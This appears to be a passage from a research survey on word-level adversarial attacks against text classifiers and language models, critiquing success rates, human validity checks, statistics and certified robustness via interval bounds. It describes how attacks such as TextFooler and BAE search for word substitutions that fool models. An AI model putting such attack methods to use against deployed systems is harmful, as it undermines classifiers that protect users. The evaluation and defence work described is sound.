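In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) meet several of these conditions when comparing attacks that use only the model's output labels. Each attack could make up to 1,000 queries per input and change at most 10% of the words, and it had to keep sentence similarity at 0.9 or above. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 inputs per dataset and averaged three runs. However, the attacks drew replacement words from different sources, so the results don't isolate the effect of the search method.

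Which attack succeeded more often depended on the target model. When Qwen2.5, a large language model, classified film-review sentences from a prompt alone, LimeAttack succeeded on 47.2% and HQAAttack on 18.5%. After Qwen2.5 was fine-tuned on the task, LimeAttack succeeded on 22.9% and HQAAttack on 37.5%. An experiment on one target therefore can't establish that either attack is better in general.

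*OASIS* also proposes running three attacks in a fixed sequence until one succeeds. Each starts from the original text and uses whatever remains of the query budget. On Yahoo texts with ten topic labels, HQAAttack alone succeeded against the fine-tuned model on 55.8%, while HQAAttack followed by TextHoaxer and SSPAttack succeeded on 49.5%. Under the same conditions, the sequence should succeed at least as often as HQAAttack alone, because the later attacks can't undo a success by the first. Either the two experiments had different settings or the results vary by several points between runs. Chen and colleagues report averages without their spread, so readers can't tell which.

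The selected sequence also starts with HQAAttack and reached 56.5%. That is seven points above the other sequence but only 0.7 points above HQAAttack alone, so the apparent benefit of careful selection depends heavily on the baseline.

### A comparison of whole recipes

Researchers still attribute differences between complete attacks to a single component. In *WADBERT*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that labels requests to web servers as benign or malicious, and tested it with five attack recipes. The table combines the recipes' success rates with the main components TextAttack lists for them. CSIC2010 and SR-BH2020 are collections of web requests.

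| Recipe | Replacements | Search | CSIC2010 | SR-BH2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym vectors | Deletion ranking | 15.8% | 18.6% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, including words built from fragments | Masking ranking | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| BAE | BERT | Deletion ranking | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| CLARE | RoBERTa, with insertions and merges | Full greedy | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| A2T-MLM | BERT | Gradient ranking | 35.1% | 36.3% |

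Luo and colleagues offer gradient ranking as "a possible explanation" for A2T-MLM's lead, and they attribute TextFooler's last place to its less effective replacement words. Either explanation could be right, but the experiment tests neither, because the recipes differ in several components at once.

BAE is the closest match to A2T-MLM, since both take their replacement words from BERT, but A2T-MLM's success rate was 13 to 14 points higher. The two recipes differ in their ranking and sentence encoders, and A2T-MLM also has a part-of-speech filter and a limit on changed words. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, changing only the ranking from deletion to gradients never gained more than three points. Web requests are very different from reviews, so the ranking could matter more here, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

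The lead over TextFooler more likely comes from the source of replacements. In Yoo and Qi's comparison, replacements predicted by BERT also did much better than synonyms under the same gradient ranking, although a difference in filters may have contributed. Web requests contain strings such as "getUserName", which a table of synonyms is unlikely to include.

Luo and colleagues could test their explanation by rerunning A2T-MLM with deletion ranking and then with random order in place of gradient ranking, keeping the replacement words and filters the same. If the success rate stayed near 35%, gradient ranking couldn't explain the lead.

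They would also need to check whether the changed requests still work. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity scores don't guarantee that a changed request is valid or that the attack still does the same thing. If replacing a word disables the malicious code, the classifier is correct to label the request benign.

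## Do the altered texts keep their meaning, and what does requiring it cost the attack?

Changed film reviews can be invalid in the same way as changed web requests, even after passing an attack's filters. Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the label a person would choose, but one of its successful attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

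### A filter for each requirement

Asking people to check every changed text would be slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out. Attacks therefore use measurable substitutes for the four requirements of meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion.

| Requirement | Usual automatic filter | A change that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Minimum cosine similarity between word vectors or sentence vectors | "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" |
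| Grammar | Same part of speech, or a grammar checker | "can't compare" to "can't compares" |
| Overlap | Maximum edit distance or share of changed words | "not" to "now" |
| Non-suspicion | Usually none, though a classifier trained on real and altered texts could serve | "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" |

Edit distance measures overlap exactly. The similarity scores are less dependable because they come from other models, which make mistakes of their own.

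### What readers thought of the changes

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler's attacks on BERT and those of Alzantot's genetic algorithm on an LSTM. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful examples at random and collected ten ratings of each from crowdworkers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

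TextFooler's examples received a mean rating of 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum of 4, which corresponds to "agree". On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a given text.

Earlier surveys often asked how similar two texts were, which may explain their more favourable results. People may call two long passages similar because most of the words match, even if one replacement reverses the verdict.

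Morris and colleagues tested for grammatical errors with LanguageTool, an open-source checker with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the changed text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, for instance, the number of plural nouns after "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294.

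In a test of suspicion, workers read a mix of original film-review sentences and sentences changed by TextFooler, and judged which ones a computer had altered. They suspected 57% of the changed sentences and 19% of the originals. Overall, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The cost of stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and rejected any change for which LanguageTool reported a new error.

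They chose both thresholds from human ratings. Workers first rated pairs of words with different cosine similarities, then texts the attack produced with sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning. That threshold applies to a BERT encoder trained to compare sentences. TextFooler uses a different encoder with a threshold of about 0.88, so the two thresholds aren't on the same scale.

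| | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating for meaning, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Mean rating for meaning, strict version | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, strict version | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 points on these datasets, and by 80 and 87 points on two textual entailment datasets. Workers also found it harder to tell original from changed sentences, and their accuracy fell to 58.8%.

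Morris and colleagues removed the filters from the strict version one at a time to see which had the largest effect. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Filter removed | Long film reviews | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

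On film-review sentences, removing the word filter raised the success rate by 42 points, removing the sentence filter raised it by 18, and removing the grammar checker raised it by one. The total of 61 points is less than the 76-point gap between TextFooler and its strict version, possibly because some texts fail more than one filter and are still rejected when only one is removed. The grammar checker could therefore reject many texts on its own, even though removing it had little effect.

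On long reviews, the attack without the word filter succeeded slightly more often than ordinary TextFooler, despite the strict sentence threshold. A single replacement can do a lot of damage without changing the sentence score much.

Stricter filters also leave fewer adversarial examples for training. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 training sentences, while the strict version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data slightly lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered text, and adding the strict version's examples slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust on average over five training runs.

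### Constraints and search in one comparison

TextFooler had higher published success rates than Alzantot's genetic attack, but it also used looser constraints and a different search method. Morris and colleagues separated the two factors by running both search methods under both sets of constraints, against BERT on 1,000 sentences from film reviews.

| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search | Difference between searches |
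|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (TextFooler's) | 91.1% | 95.0% | 3.9 points |
| Strict | 10.6% | 12.0% | 1.4 points |
| Difference between constraints | 80.5 points | 83.0 points | |

Changing the constraints made a difference of over 80 points with either search method. The genetic algorithm beat greedy search by only a few points at most, so TextFooler's earlier lead came from looser constraints. Genetic search also used far more queries per input than greedy search, with 3,226 compared to 77 under loose constraints and 4,432 compared to 27 under strict ones.

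The paper gives two success rates for ordinary TextFooler on film-review sentences, 86.6% in the comparison with its strict version and 91.1% here, and doesn't explain why they differ. The 4.5-point gap is larger than either difference between the search methods, but much too small to cast doubt on the effect of the constraints.

The 1.4-point difference could also be due to chance. If the two runs were independent samples of 1,000 inputs, its standard error would be

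√(0.106 × 0.894 / 1,000 + 0.120 × 0.880 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 points, exactly the size of the difference. By the same calculation, the 3.9-point difference is more than three standard errors.

The paired standard error would give a better test, because both attacks can run on the same sentences. It is √(b + c) / N, where b is the number of sentences on which only genetic search succeeds and c is the number on which only greedy search does. It leaves out sentences on which both attacks succeed or both fail, while the calculation above treats variation among them as noise. Here b − c = 14. If c = 0, the standard error is √14 / 1,000, about 0.4 points, and the lead is convincing. If b = 64 and c = 50, it is √114 / 1,000, about 1.1 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Morris and colleagues report only the totals, which fit both cases.

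### Why a high similarity score can hide a changed label

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that an encoder adds up the vectors of a text's words, and that all word vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. If two texts of n words differ in k of them, then u · v = n − k and both vectors have length √n, so

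cos(u, v) = (n − k) / n = 1 − k / n.

Replacing one word in a 15-word window with an unrelated word gives a similarity of 14 / 15, or 0.93, which is above TextFooler's threshold. An antonym can score higher, because words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. If the two words have a similarity of 0.5, the texts have a similarity of 14.5 / 15, or 0.97. The formula measures how much of the text stayed the same, but the correct label may depend on the one word that changed.

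Real encoders are more complicated, but Chiang and Lee found that they behave much the same way. In news items that TextFooler had attacked, they replaced one to ten of the words it had changed, using one kind of replacement at a time. Average similarity to the original stayed at roughly 0.80 or above with random common words, and was almost the same with antonyms as with synonyms. Scores for the different kinds overlapped so much that no threshold could separate valid changes from invalid ones.

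Word similarity works better for some purposes. Chiang and Lee tested how well it separates synonyms in the right sense from five other kinds of word. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and, according to them, 0.5 for guessing.

| Kind of word to reject | Separation from right-sense synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
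| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitted vectors were good at rejecting antonyms, which their designers adjusted them to do. But raising the threshold tends to favour other forms of a word over true synonyms. The strict version of TextFooler often changes only a word's form. For example, it made BERT label "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" positive by changing "film" to "films".

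Chiang and Lee count most such changes as invalid because they are ungrammatical. That seems too strict for a sentiment classifier. Anyone who reads the sentence about skipping the films can tell that the reviewer disliked what they saw, so the classifier made a real error.

They also showed that the grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and made an average of 4.37 verbs per item ungrammatical, but it then reported only 0.97 errors per item. So although LanguageTool detects no new errors in the strict attack's examples, they may still contain some.

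Filtering is harder because the sources of replacement words offer few suitable synonyms. Chiang and Lee looked at the top 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had changed in news items. On average, the list from counter-fitted vectors contained 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, and the list BERT produced with the original word hidden contained 0.08. According to WordNet, more than 27 of the 30 words in each list were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original. Chiang and Lee consider most of these unsuitable, but they didn't have people rate them. WordNet can miss words that would fit a particular sentence, so the true number of valid candidates is probably somewhat higher.

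An attacker can also search for a filter's mistakes. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, John Morris (2020) attacked the sentence encoders themselves by replacing words with antonyms and looking for the combinations that kept the similarity score highest.

### Do readers still give the original label?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) came to the harshest conclusion about validity in *BERT is Robust!*. They asked crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that single replacements preserved the meaning. When workers saw the surrounding words, the mean rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree") for only 24% of TextFooler's replacements, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

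An attack usually replaces several words. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) the probability that an attack changes i words, then

P(every replacement is valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × q^i.

With q = 0.24, the probability is 24% for one replacement, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and about 1% of BAE's preserve meaning.

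The formula assumes that replacements are independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because several small changes add up for a reader. But valid replacements may also cluster in certain texts, in which case more attacks than estimated would consist entirely of valid ones. The definition of validity matters even more, because a text with one poor synonym can still be clearly positive. This method therefore rejects many examples whose correct label hasn't changed.

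Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers, using texts of up to 50 words. They asked 378 people to label texts and say whether they thought a computer had altered them. For a separate set, participants compared the original with the altered version and rated how well it kept the meaning, from 1 to 4. The table gives the results for seven of the attacks.

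| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected an alteration | Mean rating for kept meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| Unchanged texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

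Across all nine attacks, participants chose the original label for 71.9% of changed texts. They also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of unchanged texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on changed texts.

Readers did not give the original label significantly less often to texts altered by TextFooler than to unchanged texts, but they gave its changes only a middling rating for preserving meaning. An evaluator would therefore accept most of its examples if only the label had to stay the same, but would reject many if the meaning also had to stay the same.

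BAE's result supports the objection to using masked language models to choose replacement words. Although BAE uses a strict sentence filter, readers agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often readers chose the original label. Texts with more changes were less clear and more suspicious, so limiting the number of changed words may make an attack harder to notice without making readers more likely to choose the original label.

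People don't do better when they carry out the attack themselves. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to replace words in long film reviews until a RoBERTa classifier changed its label. The workers saw the classifier's response after every attempt. They succeeded on 86% of reviews without restrictions, but on only 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

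Other people then rated the sentiment of the resulting texts. Of the workers' successful texts, 58% kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, 86% for the faster genetic attack and 82% for BAE. BAE did much better here than in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, probably in part because one wrong word matters less in a long review. Mozes and colleagues also averaged several ratings per text and left out texts whose mean rating was exactly neutral, which would remove some doubtful cases.

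Among the altered texts that failed to fool the classifier, 90% of the workers', 98% of the genetic attack's and 97% of BAE's kept their sentiment. All three shares were higher than for the texts that succeeded. Some reviews may have been ambiguous from the start, but selecting texts because they fool the classifier would produce the same pattern.

To illustrate how selection works with made-up numbers, suppose that 1,000 altered texts pass a filter and that the original label is still correct for 950 of them. The classifier mislabels 2% of those 950, or 19 texts. For the other 50, whose correct label has changed, it gives the new correct label 80% of the time, or for 40 texts. The attack counts all 59 as successes, but the classifier is right about 40 of them. About two thirds of the successes are therefore invalid, even though 95% of the texts that passed the filter kept their correct label.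 With a more accurate classifier, the invalid share would be larger.

### Automatic checks in recent work

Papers still commonly use cosine similarity as evidence that altered texts are valid. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which attacks language models on classification and free-text tasks, measures preserved meaning by the cosine similarity between original and altered texts, using the same encoder as TextFooler. When an attack already filters its texts by similarity under this encoder, the threshold guarantees a high average, so reporting that average adds little.

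*LBA* (2026) used a large language model, GPT-4o, to check texts from five label-only attacks on BERT. One rate was meant to show whether the attacks had succeeded by changing the meaning, and the other measured fluency. For film-review sentences, the meaning rate ranged from 60.6% to 66.2% and the fluency rate from 28.4% to 38.0%. For news items, the meaning rate ranged from 73.2% to 87.4% and the fluency rate from 9.7% to 15.5%. The paper's own attack had the highest rate in all four cases, but its fluency rates were still low.

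GPT-4o can follow a changed argument better than a similarity score, but the replacement that fools the target model may also fool GPT-4o, making a valid adversarial example look invalid. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film-review sentences correctly, so some disagreement comes from its own mistakes. An evaluator can estimate how many mistakes it makes by having people rate a sample of the same texts. Models that judge free-text outputs make similar errors.

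### What strict filters throw away

Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences reject many valid changes. Morris and colleagues chose the thresholds at which raters agreed on average, but Hauser and colleagues' workers also accepted some replacements with lower scores. Valid adversarial examples may therefore be more common than the strict attack's low success rate suggests.

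Tests with less extreme settings showed that much of TextFooler's success depended on comparing each new text with the previous version instead of the original. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Comparison text | News topics | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
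| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence filter lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points on either dataset when it compared each altered text with the previous version. Comparing it with the original text instead, at the same threshold, lowered the rate by 64 points on news topics and 42 on Yelp. The attack still fooled BERT on about half of the Yelp reviews, so the conclusion that BERT is robust depends on accepting an even stricter filter.

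A word filter also reduces the success of attacks that get their candidates from BERT. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate on news topics fell from 79.4% to 20.7% and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. The filter removes antonyms, but it also removes any suitable word whose vector is too far from the original word's. The drop in success therefore includes both invalid texts that the filter should reject and valid ones that it rejects by mistake, and only human ratings of the rejected texts could show how many there are of each.

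### Does a change have to go unnoticed?

An adversarial example must, by definition, keep its correct label. Researchers disagree about whether the text must also look natural. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that people and grammar checkers can easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so attacks that produce them would hardly work on a real system. It accepts such attacks only as a way to make models more robust.

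Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that many harmful texts have to work on people as well as on a classifier. If an attack gives a phishing email awkward vocabulary or a fake news story nonsensical names, the text may get past the detector but fail to convince its readers.

But real attackers don't always need to write well. An insult can still offend with one clumsy word in it, and a malicious web request may never have a human reader. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves conclude that the right criteria depend on the threat model, and they make an exception for systems that don't involve or affect people.

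Their participants also knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, and half the texts in that part of the questionnaire were altered. If only one message in 1,000 were altered and readers were as suspicious as in the study, they would have a 60% chance of suspecting the altered message, but they would also suspect about 214 of the 999 ordinary ones. Suspicion alone would be a poor way to catch an attacker, though people who aren't looking for alterations would presumably raise fewer false alarms.

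An evaluator who wants to know whether a model reads text consistently may not need to test whether people find the altered text suspicious. "Skip the films" is useful evidence of an error even if someone notices the change. If the system under attack has human moderators, the evaluator should measure how often they would stop the text.

### Discarding invalid texts after the attack

An evaluator can check whether the altered texts keep their meaning during the search or after it. The results can differ because an attack usually stops at its first success. Suppose a classifier labels "A tender and funny story" positive, and replacing "funny" with "laughable" makes the label negative. The attack stops, but a reader then decides that "laughable" is a criticism, so the evaluator discards the text and records no valid success. A filter during the search could have rejected "laughable" and let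 the attack try other words.

If a filter had rejected "laughable" during the search, the attack would have continued. It might have kept "amusing" and then replaced "story" with "tale", and the classifier might have labelled "A tender and amusing tale" negative. That would be a real error, and the evaluator would have missed it by checking only the first success.

The number of valid successes left after a check is therefore a minimum. On news topics, TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of inputs, and Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of its successes were valid. Multiplying the two gives 3.4% of inputs, but a search that continued past invalid texts might find valid errors on many more. The study by Mozes and colleagues has the same limitation. Its workers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review, but raters saw only the first one that fooled the classifier, so some workers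 may have found a valid text later.

Filtering during the search lets the attack continue after an invalid text, but it doesn't guarantee more valid successes, because it can send a greedy search down a different path that fails. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack that builds its changed text piece by piece, compares it with the original at several checkpoints, and adjusts the list of candidate words. The comparison uses cosine similarity, so the attack can still accept texts whose meaning has changed.

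People would be more reliable, but using them during the search costs too much. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating, so at ten ratings per text, checking 866 successful texts would cost about $520, and checking 50 candidates for each of 1,000 inputs would cost $30,000. It is cheaper to filter automatically during the search, let the attack collect several successes per input, and have people check those. Even a good filter doesn't replace the human check, because an attack that tries more candidates is more likely to find one that the filter wrongly accepts.

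## What does accuracy under attack say about a model, and what can be proved?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can prove that a model makes an error but can't rule out errors on texts it didn't try. For the long film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Robin Jia and colleagues, the permitted substitutions allow a median of 10^31 texts per review. The genetic attack in the same experiments keeps 60 texts and runs for 40 rounds, so it tests almost none of them.

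A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound, by showing for some inputs that no permitted text causes an error. With clean accuracy added, the order is

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

All four have to be shares of the same inputs. The chain also holds only if the attack stays within the permitted set B(x) and the proof covers all of that set. The attack need not search all of B(x), and the proof may also cover texts outside it.

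The most important assumption is that every text in B(x) has the same correct label as x. If B(x) allowed "doubt" to replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", a certificate would prove that the model wrongly labels "I highly doubt it" as praise.

### Several attacks on the same inputs

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly. Attack A succeeds on 500 of those 900, attack B succeeds on 450, and both succeed on 300.

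| Attack | Inputs broken | Inputs still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 500 | 400 | 40% |
| B alone | 450 | 450 | 45% |
| A and B together | 500 + 450 − 300 = 650 | 250 | 25% |

The model remains correct under both attacks on only 250 inputs, so its robust accuracy over all the texts that either attack may use is at most 25%, a much tighter bound than either attack gives alone.

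The 40% and the 45% are not enough to calculate the 25%. If A also broke every input that B broke, the joint accuracy would be 40%. If the attacks had as few broken inputs in common as possible, they would break all 900 inputs between them and the joint accuracy would be 0%. To measure joint accuracy, an evaluator has to run both attacks on the same inputs and record the results for each input.

Averaging the two accuracies gives 42.5%, the expected accuracy against an attacker who tries only one attack on each input, choosing A or B with equal probability. This average may be useful to someone who expects a mixture of attackers, but it isn't the accuracy against an attacker who can try both. Adding a third attack that never succeeds would raise the average to (40 + 45 + 90) / 3, or 58.3%, while the joint accuracy would stay at 25%.

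In one result from *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the average accuracy across attacks is much higher than the accuracy against all of them together. The paper's defence trains word vectors so that synonyms lie close together. One variant for BERT, which measures closeness by the largest difference in any single coordinate, kept an accuracy on long film reviews of 57.5% under PWWS, 45.2% under a genetic attack, 40.9% under particle swarm, and 22.2% under HLA, an attack that uses only the predicted label. The average is 41.5%, but if all four attacks were run on the same reviews, the model classified at most 22.2% of them correctly under every attack. The paper describes HLA as easier to defend against, and HLA did the least damage to the main version of the defence. An evaluator who left it out for that reason would have greatly overestimated this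 variant's robustness.

Different attacks can also produce the same accuracy. On Yahoo texts, the main BERT version's accuracy was 70.0% under each of the four attacks. The attacks may have found every error, or they may all have missed the same ones, and a certificate could show which.

### Fresh attacks and fixed test sets

An evaluator can rank models by running an attack separately on each one, or by testing them all on a fixed set of adversarial texts built against other models. One such set is AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark of altered texts from the GLUE collection of language-understanding tasks. With a fixed set, every model is tested on the same texts, people have to check the labels only once, and a test takes only one query per text.

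A model's error on one of these texts is as real as one that a fresh attack finds. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because nobody has searched for a text that would fool this particular model. Accuracy on a fixed set is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the inputs in the set, but usually a loose one. The inputs also aren't a random sample of the task, since the builders could include only those on which an attack on some other model had succeeded.

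The looseness also differs between models. Suppose models P and Q each have a robust accuracy of 30%, and P shares its pretrained base with the surrogate model that the builders attacked. Texts that fool the surrogate tend to fool P too, so P might score 40% on the set and Q 65%. A fresh attack might bring both down to 35%. The surrogate itself would score 0% if the builders kept only texts that fooled it, even if it were more robust than P and Q.

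*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found this kind of problem in a related type of test set. An algorithm called AFLite removes natural examples that are easy for an adversary model and leaves the rest unchanged. With the strongest adversary, all the models tested on two textual entailment datasets scored between about 35% and 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels, so a few more correct answers could move a model several places in the ranking. The paper warns that the remaining examples can be unfairly hard for models with the same pretrained base as the adversary. Altered texts that builders select with a surrogate are likely to have the same bias.

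A better score on a fixed set of texts therefore supports the claim that one model handles those texts better than another. To test whether it is also harder to attack, researchers have to run a new attack on each model, with the same search space and query budget. Even then, the ranking may hold only for that attack. In Yoo and Qi's experiments, for example, the ranking of BERT and RoBERTa reversed when the replacement words came from a different source.

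### Denominators, small samples and query counts

In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) reported an attack success rate of 93.75% against BERT and 0% against RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions. They concluded that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 were remarkably resilient. The table shows the counts behind these rates.

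| Target model | Attack | Inputs correct before the attack | Successful attacks | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TextFooler | 48 of 100 | 45 | 48 |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 7 of 20 | 7 | 60 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | probably 7 of 20 | 0 | 168 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 7 of 20 | 0 | 240 |

The paper's formula for attack success rate divides by all inputs, which would give 45 / 100, or 45%, for the first row. But its algorithm and a later definition divide by the inputs the model originally got right, and the reported 93.75% is 45 / 48. A reader who trusted the formula would calculate accuracy under attack by subtracting 93.75% from the original accuracy of 48%, and get a negative number.

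**Rates of 0% and 100%** need particular care in small samples. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n), is zero when p is 0 or 1, even if n is only seven. A better way to judge a run without any successes is to ask how high the true success rate could be before such a run became unlikely. If the true rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

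For seven attacks, r is 35%. BERT-Attack could therefore succeed on about a third of the inputs that RoBERTa gets right and still fail on all seven in this sample. By the same reasoning, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate of 65%. The 45 successes out of 48 give a 95% interval from about 83% to 99%. To show with the same confidence that a success rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need to attack about 300 correctly classified inputs without succeeding once.

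Even the count of seven isn't entirely certain for RoBERTa. One table in the paper puts its original accuracy at 35% and another at 20%. The 20% figure would leave only four inputs to attack and raise the limit to 53%. Gidatkar and colleagues also report an average of 239.71 queries. Since the total number of queries must be a whole number, that average is possible with seven attacks but not with four, so seven is probably right. The average of 167.57 for Flan-T5 also points to seven attacks.

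**The original accuracies** also call for caution. Guessing would correctly label about half of the film-review sentences that BERT had to classify as positive or negative. The BERT classifier that Zeng and colleagues attacked was right on about 90% of such sentences, which suggests that the one with 48% had never learned the task. Its correct answers may have been luck, so losing them is weak evidence about a trained BERT classifier. By contrast, a model that gives every text the same label has an attack success rate of 0%, even though it ignores the text.

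The models also had different tasks. According to the paper's description of its methods, BERT classified sentiment, while RoBERTa answered questions about Wikipedia articles and faced a different attack from Flan-T5. To compare "overall robustness", Gidatkar and colleagues average BERT's scores under two attacks but use one attack for each of the other models. The ranking could therefore reflect differences in the models, the tasks or the attacks.

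Query counts rise when attacks fail, because a failed attack has tried all its candidates. Gidatkar and colleagues treat the 240 queries as computation that RoBERTa's robustness requires, and divide its robustness score by them to measure efficiency. But the attacker makes these queries, not the defender, so a model that forces attackers to make more queries looks less efficient on this measure.

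Two models need the same query limit for a fair comparison. If an evaluator stops the attack on one model after 100 queries and the attack on another after 1,000, the first model has an easier test. More queries can turn some of its correct answers into errors but can't undo an attack that has already succeeded, so its accuracy under attack is a looser upper bound.

### Proving robustness with interval bounds

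A classifier is robust on an input if the correct label still scores highest in the worst permitted case. That case is easy to find for a simple linear classifier. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up one number for each word and labels a text positive if the total is above zero. In the example text "Funny warm film", each word has two permitted substitutes.

| Original word | Permitted substitutes | Lowest contribution |
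|---|---|---|
| funny (+1.2) | amusing (+0.9), comical (+0.3) | +0.3 |
| warm (+0.8) | tender (+0.5), cosy (+0.2) | +0.2 |
| film (+0.1) | movie (0.0), picture (−0.2) | −0.2 |

The original total is 2.1. Replacing each word with its worst permitted substitute gives "Comical cosy picture", whose total is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3. This is still positive, so the classifier is right on all 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions of the text. The proof required only nine numbers.

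In a neural network, the effect of one word can depend on the others, so choosing the worst substitute for each word separately no longer works. Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation instead, a method from research on images. It keeps track of the range that each number inside the network could take:

1. For each position, the method collects the vectors of the original word and its permitted substitutes. It records the lowest and highest value in each coordinate, which gives a box that contains all the vectors.
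2. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. To find the highest possible output, the method uses the upper end of a range where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. It does the reverse for the lowest output.
3. Many activation functions never decrease, so the method applies them to both ends of the range. Where an LSTM multiplies two numbers, the method calculates the four products of their end points and keeps the smallest and the largest.
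4. After the last layer, the method has a range for the score of each label. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, the method has certified the input.

The ranges contain every value the allowed substitutions can produce, but also some values that none of them can. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0) and its only substitute has (0, 1). The box then runs from 0 to 1 in both coordinates. A layer that adds the coordinates outputs 1 for either word, but the method computes a range of 0 to 2. If the classifier is right whenever this sum is above 0.5, it is right for both words, but the method can't prove this because its range includes sums below 0.5. The excess usually grows from layer to layer.

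Jia and colleagues therefore train their models to keep the ranges narrow. The training minimises

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

where κ sets the weight of robustness. They begin with tiny boxes and enlarge them gradually, because starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by five points for one model, a convolutional network (CNN). The models also learn to rearrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit more closely. Without this step, the CNN never reached a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the development data.

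### How close the bounds come

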